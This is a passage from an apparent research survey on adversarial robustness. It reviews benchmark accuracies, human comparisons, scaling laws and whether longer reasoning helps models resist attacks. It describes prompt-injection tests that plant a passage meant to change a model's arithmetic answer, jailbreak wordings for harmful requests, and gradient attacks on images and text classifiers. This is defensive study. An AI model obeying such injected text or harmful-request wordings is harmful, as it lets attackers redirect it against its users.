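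In the constructed tasks, the label coordinate is always right on unaltered inputs. In natural tasks, fragile features can be wrong even there. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test pictures on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and finds that fragile features mislead the standard networks on these pictures. Some adversarial examples in natural tasks may also not involve predictive features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of network weights. A better training method might remove such bugs even if robust features were hard to learn.

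### Robust accuracy on image benchmarks

In the constructed tasks, a fast learner does no better than chance once the label coordinate is gone. If photographs were the same, adversarial training would fail completely. In July 2026, Bunzel collected results for all 186 robust models on RobustBench, published from 2018 to 2024. The table shows these models' average results alongside those of the best ordinary model for each data set. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories and ImageNet has 1,000.

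| Data set | Permitted change | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy of the same models | Best ordinary model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in each colour value | 53.4% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 76.4% | 91.8% | 99.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 in each colour value | 32.1% | 66.6% | 96.1% | 1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 in each colour value | 46.7% | 73.1% | 91.0% | 0.1% |

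The best models do much better than these averages. An adversarially trained model from 2024 with about a billion parameters reached 71% robust accuracy and 83.9% standard accuracy on ImageNet, according to *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025).

All these scores are far above chance, so the fourth premise is false in its strongest form, but a weaker form could still be true. Suppose that 80% of CIFAR-10 pictures had robust features that a fast algorithm could learn, and that in the other 20% the robust features were as well hidden as in the cryptographic tasks. A fast learner could then score at most 82%, by classifying the first 80% correctly and guessing among the ten classes for the rest. Today's scores are compatible with such a mixture of Worlds 4 and 5.

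Robust training also lowers standard accuracy. Part of the gap in the table arises because the best ordinary models have better architectures. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of the same architecture, the average loss was 7.9 and 4.0 percentage points for the two CIFAR-10 settings, 14.0 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet. We would expect this if networks gave up useful but fragile features and did not find robust ones to replace them. We cannot tell from these losses whether the robust features are missing, need more examples, need a larger network or take too long to find.

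### How well people do on the same pictures

The comparison with people tests the first premise. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the best network had 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered test pictures it got wrong. On average, they classified about 64% correctly, about 25 points less than on the unaltered versions. If they had also correctly classified every picture the network got right, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%.

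This is probably an overestimate for the altered pictures, because people would make some mistakes on the unaltered ones too. It is also not a robust accuracy, because the attack was aimed at the network, and one aimed at people could have caused more mistakes.

The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid, meaning that the labelled object was no longer recognizable. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people saw the same wrong object. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. So the benchmark is part of the reason networks fall short of perfect scores, but they still score about 17 points below people.

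The human results do not necessarily put part of CIFAR-10 in World 1, where no robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues observed that differently labelled pictures are usually far apart, so in principle a classifier could identify the original picture even when people see something else. The human results make a perfect score implausible for anything that sees as people do, but they do not rule it out for every classifier.

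### More data, larger networks and more training

If robust accuracy rises as training grows, we can ask how much training would be enough. The same 2024 study trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. It fitted the loss, a measure of error that mixes performance on altered and unaltered pictures, with the formula

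$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is now the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training pictures, and $A$, $B$, $a$, $b$ and $E$ are constants. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms vanish and $E$ remains. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the artificial pictures. Even with perfect ones, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%.

Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the study's best network needed. By the study's estimate, that would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The plateau agrees with the human estimate of 90.46%, which suggests that invalid pictures cause it, but a mixture of easy and hard pictures could also produce a plateau.

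The study also found that earlier methods wasted computation. With the same training budget as the previous record holder, a network less than a third as large scored one point higher, mainly because it was trained on more pictures. This favours World 5. The artificial pictures weaken the case for World 3. The generators were trained on real pictures, and if those came only from the CIFAR-10 training set, the generators could not add information that the set lacked. One network trained entirely on artificial pictures reached 71.7%, compared with 47% for the network of Schmidt and colleagues in 2018. The original 50,000 pictures apparently held more information about robust classification than earlier training extracted.

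Size also helps with text classifiers. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the computation adversarial training needs, including the search for adversarial examples, to hold an attack's success rate to 10% or less without lowering ordinary accuracy by more than two points. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose words or word fragments that change the classifier's answer. The computation grew roughly as the 0.35 power of scale on a data set of film reviews (uncertainty range 0.15 to 0.54) and as the 0.40 power on a password-matching task (0.24 to 0.55). At these estimated rates, a model ten times as large needs only 2.2 to 2.5 times as much defensive training, so the defence becomes a smaller share of the total computation. In a case study on spam, training against a weaker attack did not reach the target at any size.

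Some results on network size concern a different kind of robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But its attacks were random noise, geometric masks, inserted objects and common image corruptions. None of these involves a search for the worst alteration, so a network could do well on all of them and still have a high robust error.

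Smooth improvement with size and computation fits World 5 best, since a learner for a cryptographic task would stay near chance until it had enough time to find the secret. But no curve for a single data set can distinguish the worlds, because Worlds 4 and 5 differ in how the necessary time grows with the dimension of the input, and every CIFAR-10 picture has the same dimension. A direct test would measure the computation needed to reach the same robust accuracy on a series of similar tasks with larger and larger inputs. Even then, fast growth might only mean that adversarial training is a poor algorithm.

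### More computation for each answer

World 2 would suggest that ordinary models fail because they spend too little time on each input. If so, giving them more time should make them more robust. Researchers can easily test this with reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, by changing how long the models reason.

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI did this with the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models, without any adversarial training for the tasks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, where the attacker could write anything to change the answer, for example to 42. As the models reasoned for longer, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero. This did not happen with requests for harmful information, where the rules are less clear and attackers often found a wording that the rules did not plainly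 forbid.

Images were also an exception. McDonald and colleagues report that on Attack-Bard, more reasoning reduced the attack's success rate against a version of o1 only from 46% to 39%. They suspected that reasoning helps only if a model can already make sense of the altered picture. To test this, they compared three related models with different amounts of adversarial training. Each model answered either immediately or after up to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning.

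| Model | Adversarial training | Original pictures, without → with reasoning | Altered pictures, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Heavy | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

With only 200 pictures, LLaVA-v1.5's 6.5-point gain on altered pictures was not statistically significant by the study's standard, while the other gains were. A larger model did not make up for a lack of adversarial training. On a harder test with 1,000 possible answers, reasoning raised a 90-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on altered pictures only from 27.0% to 27.5%.

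McDonald and colleagues also attacked the three models directly, using gradients and allowing changes of up to 64/255 in each colour value. They added computation by repeating an instruction in the prompt that contradicted the attacker's goal. With five repetitions, the average number of steps before the attack succeeded rose from 25 to 63 for Delta2-LLaVA, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-v1.5. The extra computation slowed the attacks, which matters in practice, but this does not necessarily lower the robust error, which includes any successful alteration however long it takes to find.

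Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that small open models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer, provided the reasoning was hidden from attackers. When attackers had access to it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

These results count against the simplest version of World 2, in which ordinary image models would become robust if given more time. Adversarial training made much more difference than reasoning, which suggests that the models lacked suitable features rather than time. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use their time better. Written reasoning also differs greatly from the slow classifiers in the constructed World 2 tasks, which search through every codeword or every possible secret. If robust image classification needed a search of that kind,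 giving models a few thousand extra tokens would not reveal it.
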